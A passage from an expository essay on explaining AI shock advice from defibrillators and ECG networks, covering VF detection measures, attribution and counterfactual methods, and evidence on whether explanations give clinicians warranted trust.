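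- l = Σ|vᵢ + vᵢ₋ₕ| / Σ(|vᵢ| + |vᵢ₋ₕ|)

Here h is half the length of a typical wave, in samples. The formula works because a sine wave of height A is on average 2A/π from zero and moves a total of 4A up and down in each cycle. Dividing the first sum by the second therefore gives h/π.

For the VF-like pattern, the two sums are 79 and 66, so h is 3.76, which rounds to 4. Adding the shifted copy leaves 20 out of a possible 158, a leakage of 0.13. For the beat-like pattern, the sums are 18 and 32, and h rounds to 2. The tall QRS complex lands on a nearly flat stretch, so nothing cancels and the leakage is 1.00. Amann and colleagues counted a strip as VF if the leakage was below 0.406, or below 0.625 when the waves were small compared with the last QRS complex the method had found.

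The third measure concerns irregularity. In *Detecting Ventricular Fibrillation by Time-Delay Methods*, Amann, Tratnig and Unterkofler (2007) plot each voltage against the voltage half a second later, lay a grid of 40 by 40 boxes over the plot, and count the boxes that contain a point:

- d = (boxes visited) / 1600

A trace with d above 0.15 counts as VF. In the examples, a sinus rhythm visited 74 boxes (d = 0.05) and a VF trace visited 295 (d = 0.18). Each eight-second trace was sampled 50 times a second, which gives at most 375 points, so most of the VF points landed in a box of their own.

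The two invented patterns can't show this difference, because both repeat exactly every half second. Each voltage equals the voltage half a second later, so every point falls on the diagonal. The diagonal has only 40 boxes, so d can't exceed 0.025. A perfectly regular VT at 240 beats per minute would give the same result, and this measure would class it with the healthy rhythms even though it needs a shock.

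| Measure | VF | Beats | Sentence about the VF trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 75% | 12.5% | "The trace is above threshold for 75% of the time." |
| Leakage | 0.13 | 1.00 | "A copy shifted by half a wave cancels 87% of the trace." |
| Boxes visited | 0.18 | 0.05 | "The voltage now says little about the voltage half a second later." |

Anyone with the stored trace can check these sentences. They also avoid the overdetermination problem, since each describes all the peaks at once. But a true sentence about the trace isn't necessarily the reason for the advice. If a device compares the threshold count with a limit, the first sentence and the limit together explain the advice. If the device uses a network trained on raw voltages, the same sentence only describes the patient's ECG, and the network may have used something else.

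A single measure also misses a lot of VF. Amann and colleagues tested each method on 333,583 eight-second windows without removing noisy or changing rhythms. With the published limits, leakage detected only 18.8% of VF, although it almost never raised a false alarm. The box count detected 79.0%, with a specificity of 97.8%. When the limits were reset to give a specificity of 99%, leakage detected 59.7% and the box count 70.4%. The scoring was harsh, because a window that ended in VF counted as VF even if most of it showed another rhythm. Still, many VF traces evidently lack the property that each explanation names.

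Most such tests also used hospital or monitor recordings. *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms*, which combined 30 measures, notes that only a few earlier studies had used recordings from cardiac arrests outside hospital.

### Networks fed with named measures

A network can combine several measures. Yoon and colleagues gave theirs nine inputs: the three measures above, heart rate, the spread of the intervals between R waves, the spread of the QRS heights, and three further QRS measures. They trained it on 14,000 shockable and 42,000 non-shockable segments from public, hospital and defibrillator databases, and tested it on about 1.47 million other segments.

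The network detected 98.7% of VF and made no errors on asystole or normal sinus rhythm, to the precision reported. For VT the sensitivity was 81.0%. Philips reports 78% with three measures, so nine inputs and four hidden layers may have gained very little on the hardest rhythm. (The two used different traces.)

For any verdict, a cardiologist could read the nine inputs, such as "rate 210, threshold count 61%", but not how the network weighs them. The network has four hidden layers, so a rise in the threshold count might favour "shock" when the leakage is low and have no effect when the leakage is high, and the cardiologist could not read this interaction from any single weight.

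Nine inputs are few enough to test directly. Computing exact Shapley values takes only 512 runs of the network, and trying five values of every input in every combination takes just under two million, which is feasible for such a small network. The resulting table would show where the advice changes and would support statements such as "with everything else the same, the device would have advised no shock at a threshold count below 45%".

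The weak point is the condition "with everything else the same". The threshold count and the leakage both respond to a trace that never rests at zero, so they tend to change together. Many of the two million combinations therefore could not occur in any trace a heart produces, and the network never learned how to handle them. Dividing the credit between two inputs that tend to change together is also partly arbitrary, as it was for the two stretches of VF in the invented detector.

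A property's name can be misleading or obscure. The "heart rate" and "R-wave interval" of a VF strip describe whatever waves the measuring program mistook for beats. Three of the inputs are labelled bCP, bWT and bW, names few cardiologists would recognise. Yoon and colleagues call them QRS features, while *Diagnosis of sudden cardiac arrest using principal component analysis* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists two of the three as spectral.

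Further processing can remove the names altogether. Pham and colleagues started with 31 measures and selected 8, then converted these into principal components, which are weighted sums chosen so that they don't correlate with one another:

- C = b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + … + b₈F₈

F₁ to F₈ are the measures and b₁ to b₈ the weights. The conversion handles overlapping measures well, and the final algorithm had a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 99.9% on strips without asystole, fine VF, slow VT or noise. But "the second component was high" means nothing to a doctor. The classifier is a k-nearest neighbours model, which labels a strip by the most similar strips in its training set, so a device could in principle display those strips as a different kind of explanation.

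Pham and colleagues report a mean leakage of 0.48 for shockable strips and 0.00 for non-shockable ones. A leakage of zero would mean a perfectly symmetrical wave, so VF should score close to zero and a heartbeat should score higher. Either the table contains an error or the program computed something other than the published formula, and a doctor who saw only the name of the measure could not tell that anything was wrong.

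### Finding named properties in a network trained on raw traces

A network that takes voltages has no named inputs, so researchers have to look for named properties afterwards. One way is to average many saliency maps, as Jones and colleagues did with heartbeats lined up on the R wave. The average can be described in words, such as "this class depends on the end of the QRS complex". Averaging also reduces random clutter. If the clutter is independent from beat to beat, averaging 100 beats reduces it to a tenth.

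Averaging the maps doesn't reduce an error that every map shares. Wagner and colleagues found that several methods favoured the R peak regardless of what the network was measuring, and averaging over thousands of beats would make that error look more certain. The average also describes a class of patients, so it may be wrong about the patient whose trace was stored.

This last point applies to VF but might not apply to VT. Five seconds of VT at 200 beats per minute contain about 16 complexes of much the same shape, so an engineer could average them within a single strip and still explain a single verdict.

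A concept test begins with the property instead of the map. The engineer collects one set of strips that have it, say broad complexes, and another set that don't. Both sets go through the network, and the engineer records the values in one layer for each strip and finds the direction c that best separates the two sets. The test then measures how fast the score rises when the layer's values move in that direction:

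- D = Σₖ cₖ × ∂s/∂gₖ

Here gₖ is the k-th value in the layer. Suppose the layer has two values, c is (0.8, 0.6), and the derivatives are 2 and −1. Then D = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a move towards "broad" favours a shock. The usual result is the percentage of strips with a positive D.

That percentage can be less informative than it seems. In the five-block network of Krasteva and colleagues, the score is a weighted sum of the last five numbers, so the derivatives are the weights and are the same for every strip. A concept test on those numbers could only give 0% or 100%, and the result would be the same for a strip of VT as for a strip with no complexes at all. The test can distinguish between strips when it is applied to an earlier layer.

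The choice of examples matters more, because most strips with broad complexes in a defibrillator database show VT and so are also fast. A direction labelled "broad" might therefore represent "fast", and the engineer would need paced rhythms that are slow but have broad complexes to separate the two. Repeating the test with randomly chosen sets shows how large D can be by chance, but it doesn't detect this confusion between width and rate.

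The VF measures could serve as concepts too. An engineer could check whether a layer's values predict each strip's leakage. If they do, the layer encodes the leakage, though the network may not use it. The derivative D connects the leakage to the score, but only for small changes.

### Attribution by frequency

VF may be easier to describe by frequency than by time. According to Amann and colleagues, the ECG of most normal rhythms contains strong frequencies up to about 25 hertz (cycles per second), because sharp QRS complexes contain high frequencies, whereas VF is concentrated between 3 and 10 hertz. Their spectral method finds the strongest frequency, Ω, and calculates the share of the total amplitude that lies between 0.7Ω and 1.4Ω. It identifies VF only if this share is at least 0.45 and the ECG meets three other conditions. The share is about 0.75 for the VF-like pattern above and 0.24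 for the beat-like one.

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) argue in *FreqRISE* that the important information in many time series is easier to locate by frequency than by time. Their method masks frequencies instead of stretches of the signal and scores them by how the network's output changes. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients to any representation that can be converted back into the original signal, including frequencies.

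For frequencies, the formula follows from the one for voltages. Any strip is a sum of waves, one for each frequency. Let fₖᵢ be the part of voltage i that belongs to frequency k. With a flat baseline, the attribution of frequency k is:

- Fₖ = Σᵢ fₖᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂vᵢ) da

The integral is the same average gradient as before. The parts fₖᵢ add up to vᵢ, so the attributions Fₖ still add up to s(v) − s(v′), as completeness requires, but they divide that total differently.

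Suppose a network's score depends only on the strength of a 5-hertz wave. In five seconds that wave has 25 peaks and 25 troughs. An attribution map over time would colour all of them, and a doctor would learn almost nothing from it. A map over frequency would give the whole attribution to 5 hertz, which would show the doctor that the network relied on a steady oscillation of five waves per second.

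*Time series saliency maps* tested the method on heart rate from wearable sensors, epileptic seizures in brain recordings, and forecasting. Nobody appears to have applied it to shock advice, but some difficulties are predictable. A flat line has no strength at any frequency, so the zero baseline still represents asystole. An attribution at 5.5 hertz could reflect either the heart or chest compressions, because 5.5 hertz is three times the frequency of 110 compressions per minute. Masking the high frequencies, like heavy smoothing, can make a normal rhythm look more like VT.

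### A counterfactual trace from a risk model

Unlike the methods described so far, a counterfactual trace doesn't require anyone to list the properties in advance. It is an altered version of the patient's trace on which the model gives a different output. A cardiologist can compare the two traces and describe the difference in any terms that fit.

The best-known example is *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026). Its network estimates from a ten-second hospital ECG whether a person will die suddenly within a year, not whether to give a shock. The estimate could help doctors decide who should receive an implanted defibrillator. Doctors now rely mainly on the left ventricular ejection fraction, an ultrasound measurement of how much of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

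The team trained a 64-layer network on Swedish ECGs matched to death certificates. The full collection had more than 440,000 recordings from about 180,000 patients, according to *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* in Scientific American. The network flagged about 2.2% of patients, whose rate of sudden cardiac death was 7% a year, compared with 4.6% among patients flagged by the ultrasound test. More than 86% of the patients the network flagged had not been flagged by ultrasound. These figures are good for such a rare event, although about 93% of the flagged patients did not die suddenly within the year.

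To find out what the network responded to, the team built a second model that generates ECG waveforms. The podcast Code & Cure identifies it as a variational autoencoder, which compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers z and rebuilds the beat from them. Starting from a real low-risk patient's ECG, the team changed z in small steps, each in the direction that raised the predicted risk r:

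- new z = z + (step size) × ∂r/∂z

The generator redraws the beat after each step, and the sequence shows a low-risk heartbeat turning into a high-risk one. The generator is necessary because applying the same procedure directly to the voltages could raise the risk through tiny, scattered changes that no heart would produce. It has learned from real heartbeats, so its output tends to stay realistic.

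Cardiologists already knew many of the changes, including a shift in the heart's electrical axis, but one was new. The end of the QRS complex was slurred in lead aVL, one of the twelve views in a hospital ECG. Magnetic resonance scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring of the heart muscle. Scar tissue could break up the electrical signal and slur the complex, but Scientific American reports that Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and no biopsies have confirmed it.

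### Is the visible sign what drove the prediction?

A referee was surprised that a single lead mattered so much and asked how the network would perform with aVL alone. In response, Obermeyer and colleagues trained twelve more networks, each on one lead, and calculated two simple measures of slurring in every lead. The figures below come from the version of the study that the referees saw, in which the overall sudden death rate was about 0.5% a year.

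| Predictor | Area under the curve | Sudden deaths per year in the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Network with all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Network with aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Networks with one other lead | 0.78 to 0.82 | 2.1% to nearly 5% |
| Slurring measures in aVL | 0.58 each | 1.4% and 1.6% |

Predictive power was spread across the leads, although the visible sign was concentrated in aVL. Even the slurring measures did about as well in most other leads as in aVL, and slightly better in lead III (areas under the curve of 0.61 and 0.63). The researchers wrote that this challenged their prior belief, and they now suspect a diffuse process in the heart muscle.

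Part of the explanation is that a hospital ECG calculates aVL as half the difference between leads I and III, so a network could get everything in aVL from those two. This is another case of overdetermination, among leads rather than peaks, so blanking aVL might hardly change the prediction.

The slurring carries some information of its own. After the researchers adjusted for heart rate, the usual intervals and the electrical axis, one of the two measures in aVL was still clearly associated with sudden death, about as strongly as the axis was, but the other was not. The area under the curve was only 0.58 for slurring, compared with 0.84 for the full network, so slurring as measured this way can account for only a small part of what the network detects. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the measures as a rough stand-in for the shape that the generator revealed, and present them as a source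 of hypotheses about the heart.

The new experiments also leave open how much the original network relied on the slurring. The twelve single-lead networks show what a network can learn from each lead, but the original network may have used different information. The generator changed the slurring, the axis and other features together, so the film doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise in risk. A more direct test would add the slurring to a low-risk ECG, adjust leads I and III to match, keep everything else the same, and run the original network. If the risk barely changed, the slurring would only accompany whatever drove the prediction.

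A cardiologist looking at a counterfactual shock trace would also be tempted to explain the score by the most visible change, because that change is the easiest to describe, even though it may contribute little to it.

### What a counterfactual for VF would have to change

The risk model has an advantage over shock advice because low-risk and high-risk heartbeats have the same waves in the same order, so a small change of shape turns one into the other. No organised rhythm is that close in shape to VF. To turn the VF-like pattern into the beat-like one, a generator would have to reduce the threshold count from 75% to 12.5% and raise the leakage from 0.13 to 1.00, which means replacing nearly every sample. A doctor could learn little from comparing two traces that differ almost everywhere.

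A program that looks for the smallest change would probably alter the strip differently. It might shrink the waves until the network treated the strip as asystole, or insert one QRS complex. These changes explain different things, as different baselines do for a saliency map, and for most doctors the useful comparison is with an organised rhythm.

The generator would also need training on cardiac arrest traces, including rhythms that lie between VF and separate beats, such as polymorphic VT. Otherwise the intermediate steps could be mixtures that no heart produces.

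VT is a much better candidate for this kind of explanation. An engineer can lengthen the intervals between the complexes without changing their shape, or narrow the complexes without changing the rate, and run the network after each step. Suppose the network advises a shock for a strip at 190 beats per minute, and that advice changes when the rate is lowered to 165 but not when the complexes are narrowed by any realistic amount. The engineer can then tell the doctor that the advice for this strip depended on the rate and, within the range tested, did not depend on the width. Philips can read a similar explanation directly from its dividing surface, but here the explanation comes from a network in which nobody wrote a rule about rate.

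## When a clinician's trust in a single explanation is warranted

An accurate explanation of how a network reached its advice doesn't show that the advice was right, so the explanation alone isn't enough reason for a doctor to trust the advice more. For example, an engineer might truthfully tell a doctor that the network advised a shock because it detected a rate of 190 beats per minute. But if the patient had a sinus rhythm at 95 with tall T waves, the network may have counted every T wave as another beat, and the shock would have been a mistake.

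### What makes trust warranted

Trust is warranted if it rises when the advice is right and falls when the advice is wrong. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020), a person trusts a model if they believe it can meet some contract, such as advising a shock only for shockable rhythms, and accept the risk that it won't. Their trust is warranted only if the model's actual ability to meet the contract caused that trust.

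A researcher can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Suppose a doctor trusts a defibrillator because it has a well-designed screen. If someone secretly replaced its algorithm with a bad one, the doctor would trust it as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted even if the original algorithm was excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, which in this example means that the doctor had about the right amount of trust for the wrong reason.

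Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust, which they compare with reasons for trusting a physician. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, such as a physician's long record of correct diagnoses, and intrinsic trust comes from reasoning, as when the physician cites respectable studies. To have intrinsic trust in a network, a doctor must understand how it actually reasons and already have some idea of what good reasoning would be. A saliency map that isn't faithful can't show the doctor how the network reasons, however sensible it looks.

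Asking people whether they trust a model doesn't show which kind of trust they have. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, cardiologists approved of the written ECG explanations, and nine of the 12 also said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. But their answers had no consequences, and the researchers didn't check whether the cardiologists' trust would fall if the network got worse.

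### From the device to one verdict

A doctor can use a defibrillator's error rates to judge how far to trust it overall, provided that the test strips resemble those it will analyze in use, though most tests leave out borderline strips. The doctor can also use them to judge how far to trust a single shock-or-no-shock decision before seeing any explanation.

Suppose that 25% of the strips a device analyses are shockable, and that the device has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 strips, it correctly advises a shock for 2,375 of the 2,500 shockable ones and wrongly advises a shock for 75 of the other 7,500. So 96.9% of its 2,450 shock verdicts are correct. If only 10% of the strips were shockable, 91.3% of its shock verdicts would be correct, so the percentage depends on the patients as well as the device.

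An explanation can improve on this figure only if it tends to look different when the verdict is wrong. The table compares two invented explanations for the first group of patients.

| Explanation looks sound in | Verdict right if it looks sound | Verdict right if it looks unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of right and 85% of wrong verdicts | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| 90% of right and 30% of wrong verdicts | 99.0% | 81.9% |

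The calculation is easiest with odds:

- odds after = odds before × (share of right verdicts that look sound) / (share of wrong verdicts that look sound)

Before the doctor sees an explanation, the odds that a shock verdict is right are 2,375 to 75, or about 32 to 1. The first explanation multiplies these odds by only 90/85, or about 1.06, so it adds almost no evidence, even though a doctor would find it convincing nine times out of ten. The second multiplies them by 90/30, which raises them to 95 to 1.

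An odd-looking explanation is not proof of a mistake. Even with the better explanation, 82% of the shock verdicts that look unsound are right (last column), because right verdicts are much more common overall than wrong ones.

Explanations could matter much more for a less accurate device. The Korean hospital team's network for strips with compression artefact was right in only 66% of its shock recommendations. With an explanation as good as the second one in the table, 86% of the recommendations that looked sound would be right, compared with 22% of those that didn't, which is low enough to change a doctor's mind.

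A faithful explanation can look the same whether the verdict is right or wrong. The AED described earlier shocked a man because it mistook atrial waves for fine VF. A faithful explanation would have been that the waves were taller than 0.08 millivolts. That would have matched the algorithm perfectly but given the doctor no hint of the error, because real fine VF also exceeds that height. A faithful map that colours every compression wave is more useful if the device also recorded when the compressions happened, because the doctor can then see that the coloured waves coincide with them.

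A cardiologist can often recognize VF from the ECG alone, and an explanation adds nothing in that case. The relevant percentages are therefore those for strips the doctor finds hard to read, which could be quite different from the percentages for all strips.

### How doctors react to ECG explanations

In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023), two practising physicians examined Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG. The network was right for 74% of the test recordings. The physicians worked independently, without knowing the patients' sex, and then agreed on a joint opinion.

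Neither physician could find a feature of the waveform that consistently matched the coloured areas. They expected the same part of every QRS complex to be highlighted, as it would be if the network analysed each beat the way a doctor does, but it usually wasn't. Most of the maps for women were almost entirely dark blue, which marks low importance. The physicians guessed that the network had learned patterns typical of men and classified an ECG as female when it didn't find them. A "no shock" decision on asystole might produce an equally empty map, since it also depends on something being absent.

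The physicians became less confident in the network, but it is hard to tell whether this was warranted. The network did make many mistakes, but their confidence fell because the maps looked inconsistent, and every map came from a recording that the network had classified correctly. The study therefore doesn't show whether the maps look different when the network is wrong. Doctors also can't normally tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the two physicians had little idea of what good reasoning would look like. They would have had clearer expectations for VF or VT. They asked for the predicted probabilities and for information about the training data, which suggests that they wanted evidence of reliability as well as the maps.

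Gliner, Levy and colleagues (2025) obtained a much more favourable result with a different method in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification*. Their network diagnoses heart conditions from pictures of 12-lead ECGs, including smartphone photographs, and a purple marker shows the pixels its output is most sensitive to. They compared these markers with features that three electrophysiologists (cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm) marked by hand. The average correlation was 0.96 for atrial flutter and 0.94 for early beats from the ventricles.

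These correlations mainly show that the markers are plausible. A less prominent result is more relevant to trust. When the researchers added shadows to the pictures, the network became less accurate and some markers went wrong too. On smartphone photographs, an early version of the network often placed markers on the paper's background instead of the trace. After the researchers improved the network, the markers returned to the waves that doctors use.

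A doctor needs an explanation that gets visibly worse when the network performs worse. Gliner and colleagues showed this with examples from different networks and image qualities, but they didn't compare the markers for right and wrong diagnoses by the same network, or test whether doctors who saw the markers caught more errors. A shock network could be very accurate overall and still produce neat, convincing markers on the few strips it misreads.

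Clinicians' preferences are an even weaker guide. Beck and John showed five clinical professionals two ways of explaining an arrhythmia diagnosis. One was a saliency map. The other showed the patient's ECG next to a counterfactual version that the network would classify as normal, along with an average trace for the predicted arrhythmia. All five preferred the saliency map because it clearly marked the important parts of the ECG. The survey was tiny and didn't measure whether either display helped anyone judge a diagnosis.

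The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger experiment outside cardiology that suggests the opposite. Researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactual images did better than two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, so the two results may not conflict, but neither is a good reason to choose a display for a defibrillator.

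*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports what 23 British clinicians said about software that reads ECGs. Most didn't trust the software they already had, and medical teachers had told some of them to ignore it. Most also said they wouldn't need to understand how a future system reached its conclusions if it was accurate enough. They still liked coloured displays. One anaesthetist said that seeing part of the ECG highlighted "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws." If so, highlighting also gives clinicians unwarranted trust in wrong conclusions.

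### A trial with deliberately biased models

The largest experiment on this question, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), used chest X-rays. Its 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

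After two cases without AI, each participant saw six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of these cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to also see a heat map over the X-ray. Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

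| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The result is consistent with the maps preventing more than half of the harm or making it slightly worse.

This design is close to the test Jacovi and Miller propose, since the researchers made the model worse and recorded how people responded. Many participants followed the biased predictions. If their reliance had been fully warranted, they would have ignored those predictions and stayed near 73%.

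The maps often looked different when the model was biased. One biased model actually predicted the patient's age, but the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from e-HAIL at the University of Michigan, reproduces a map from this model for a patient who didn't have pneumonia. The map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, which lie outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. A sign of the error in an explanation therefore helps only if the doctor notices it and acts on it. A map of a shock verdict that coloured the pauses between beats could fail in the same way.

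### Other trials, including some that found a benefit

Several later experiments also found that explanations affected clinicians' feelings more than their performance. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians from nephrology and obstetrics used an assistant that displays the importance of each piece of patient data. They became significantly more confident in their decisions but not significantly more accurate. The study presents it as an advantage that the assistant lets clinicians "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy." That would help if clinicians could tell from the display which predictions were wrong, but the accuracy results give no sign that they could, so their added confidence may have been unwarranted.

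The systematic review of medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The second increase wasn't statistically significant, and part of it could have come from looking at the scan again, because the neurosurgeons saw the map last.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, describes earlier work with more encouraging results in its introduction. In 2024, Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. In 2023, Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant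 benefit. If this holds for ECGs, a map might help a junior doctor reviewing a shock more than it helps a cardiologist.

However, the same radiologists became more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, mostly without realising it. Being more willing to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is usually right, as Jabbour and colleagues' standard model was, and reduces it when the AI is wrong. So if an explanation improves accuracy in a test where most of the advice is good, that doesn't show it helps people recognise bad advice.

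*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations which readers can check against a chest X-ray encourage them to examine the evidence before they decide. The AI's advice was wrong for 6 of the 24 images, and these were the same 6 for every participant. Those images may have been harder or easier to read than the others, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of the images.

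Displaying the model's confidence, which might seem simpler than showing a map, can lead clinicians to rely on a system too much. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence displays with 28 health professionals and a system for breast cancer. High scores increased both trust and overreliance, and diagnoses became less accurate. Low scores made the professionals slower and more cautious.

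A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts with a score of 90% are right. Neural networks can give high scores to wrong verdicts, as Jekova and Krasteva's network did for the strip of VF with compression artefact. A doctor who saw that score would have had good reason to believe the verdict.

### What a trial with ECG readers would measure

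In *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) call for randomised studies that compare clinicians who see only an ECG model's predictions with clinicians who also see explanations. They want the studies to record accuracy, confidence and how often clinicians override the model's errors. They cite modest evidence that explanations are useful. In one study of maps for detecting heart attacks from ambulance ECGs, the average rating was about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

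Researchers could directly measure the two percentages in the earlier calculation for shock advice. They would show doctors a mix of right and wrong shock verdicts with their explanations, without saying which were right, and ask whether each explanation looked sound. By a standard sample-size calculation, about a dozen verdicts of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 90% versus 30%, while detecting 90% versus 85% would take almost 700 of each. Finding that many wrong shock verdicts from the invented device above would require more than 90,000 strips, but a difference that small would hardly help a doctor anyway.

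The trial should also check whether doctors respond to what an explanation contains or just to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the explanations of an AI's insulin doses in ten cases so that they no longer made sense, without telling the doctors. A cardiology version could pair a shock verdict with the explanation map from a different ECG strip. If doctors trusted the verdict just as much, the real map couldn't have been the reason for their trust.

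### The argument for relying on validation

Some critics think that doctors should base their trust on validation, meaning tests of how well a device performs, and that explanations of single cases should play no part in it. The argument has four premises:

1. A doctor's trust should depend on how likely the verdict is to be right.
2. Testing a device on representative patients measures this directly, whether or not anyone understands how the device works.
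3. An explanation of a single verdict doesn't measure it. The explanation may not match the model, and a doctor usually can't tell whether a particular explanation makes sense except by intuition.
4. A convincing explanation can raise trust in a wrong verdict.

If all four are true, explanations of single verdicts add risk without adding evidence.

Medicine has many precedents for the second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. They have also sometimes done great harm by acting on convincing theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, choosing a less accurate shock algorithm because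 it is easier to explain would give clinicians only a feeling of understanding, and more patients would die.

The third premise is close to a position that *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) attributes to Ghassemi and colleagues, that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging an individual case. Pranav Rajpurkar drew a similar conclusion from a test of saliency maps on chest X-rays that he worked on, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that the maps "are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions." The trial by Jabbour and colleagues gives the fourth premise some support, because it shows that clinicians can follow a wrong prediction even when they see a suspicious map. But the maps didn't increase the harm, so the trial isn't direct evidence that explanations make wrong advice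 more persuasive.

The second premise is weaker than it looks for a single patient, because validation measures average performance and that patient may belong to a group for which the device does much better or worse. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time overall but makes its mistakes in a predictable pattern. For example, a device might be right on 95% of strips without pacemaker spikes and 5% of strips with them. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall accuracy is 50%, but a doctor who knew the pattern could still use it very well.

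The doctor wouldn't need a saliency map to learn this pattern, because the manufacturer could report error rates separately for strips with and without spikes. Validation can therefore help the doctor judge a single recommendation too, as long as the tests include enough strips like the patient's.

The third premise is true of most saliency maps so far, but it doesn't have to be true of every explanation. If a trial showed that a certain kind of explanation looked sound for 90% of right verdicts and only 30% of wrong ones, doctors would have good reason to use it. They would be trusting the explanation because of its tested error rates, just as they trust the device. This is compatible with the critics' main idea, so the dispute is about explanations that haven't been tested this way.

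### Can explanations catch errors that validation misses?

Cinà and colleagues reply that explanations can help people detect errors, and that validation and explanation can coexist. They agree with the critics that a pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a map highlights a kidney in an image, nobody can be sure that the model recognised a kidney. But they argue that the problem is smaller for data such as a patient's body mass index or blood glucose, because a doctor can judge whether those values are a sensible reason for a prediction.

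The ECG has both kinds of data. A single voltage is more like a pixel, whereas "the rate is 190" is more like a glucose reading. In the example of the tall T waves, a doctor told that the rate is 190 could count the R waves, get 95 and know that the advice was based on a mistake. A map that coloured both the R waves and the T waves would be much harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the network was measuring the interval between them. The reply is therefore more convincing for explanations that name a property of the waveform, provided that they are faithful.

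Training might help too. Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers often misuse p-values, yet few people conclude that science should give up significance tests. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that the explanation contains something a trained doctor could find. No amount of training would have helped with the AED whose faithful explanation of its error also fitted real VF.

They also argue that developers save time and money by using explanations to discard implausible models before clinical testing. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept this, since an engineer who examines thousands of maps is studying the model's general behaviour.

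The critics' position is harder to defend when the patient is unfamiliar. Clinical trials often leave out kinds of patients that doctors later treat, and a network can become unreliable when its input differs from its training data. If a defibrillator meets a child with a rare rhythm, its published error rates may be a very poor guide to whether its advice is right, and an explanation might be the only clue that something is wrong. Gliner and colleagues found some evidence for this when they saw misplaced markers on smartphone photographs.

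Explanations are also least tested on unfamiliar strips, so a doctor can't assume that a sensible-looking explanation means the verdict is safe. It would be more direct to measure how much the strip differs from the training set and warn the doctor if the difference is large. This doesn't require an explanation of the verdict, but the warning would need its own validation.

### Accountability

The remaining reply is that doctors owe patients and families reasons, regardless of how those reasons affect accuracy. Okada (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, lists justification among the main purposes of explanation and argues that explainable systems let people audit and defend decisions.

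Okada also describes a randomised trial of a model designed to recognise cardiac arrests from emergency calls. The trial didn't show that the model was effective, and the researchers suspected that some dispatchers distrusted it because it gave no reasonable explanation. Even an accurate system can't help a patient if people ignore it. But the trial didn't test whether explanations would have changed the dispatchers' behaviour, and explanations might have led dispatchers to follow wrong alerts as well as right ones.

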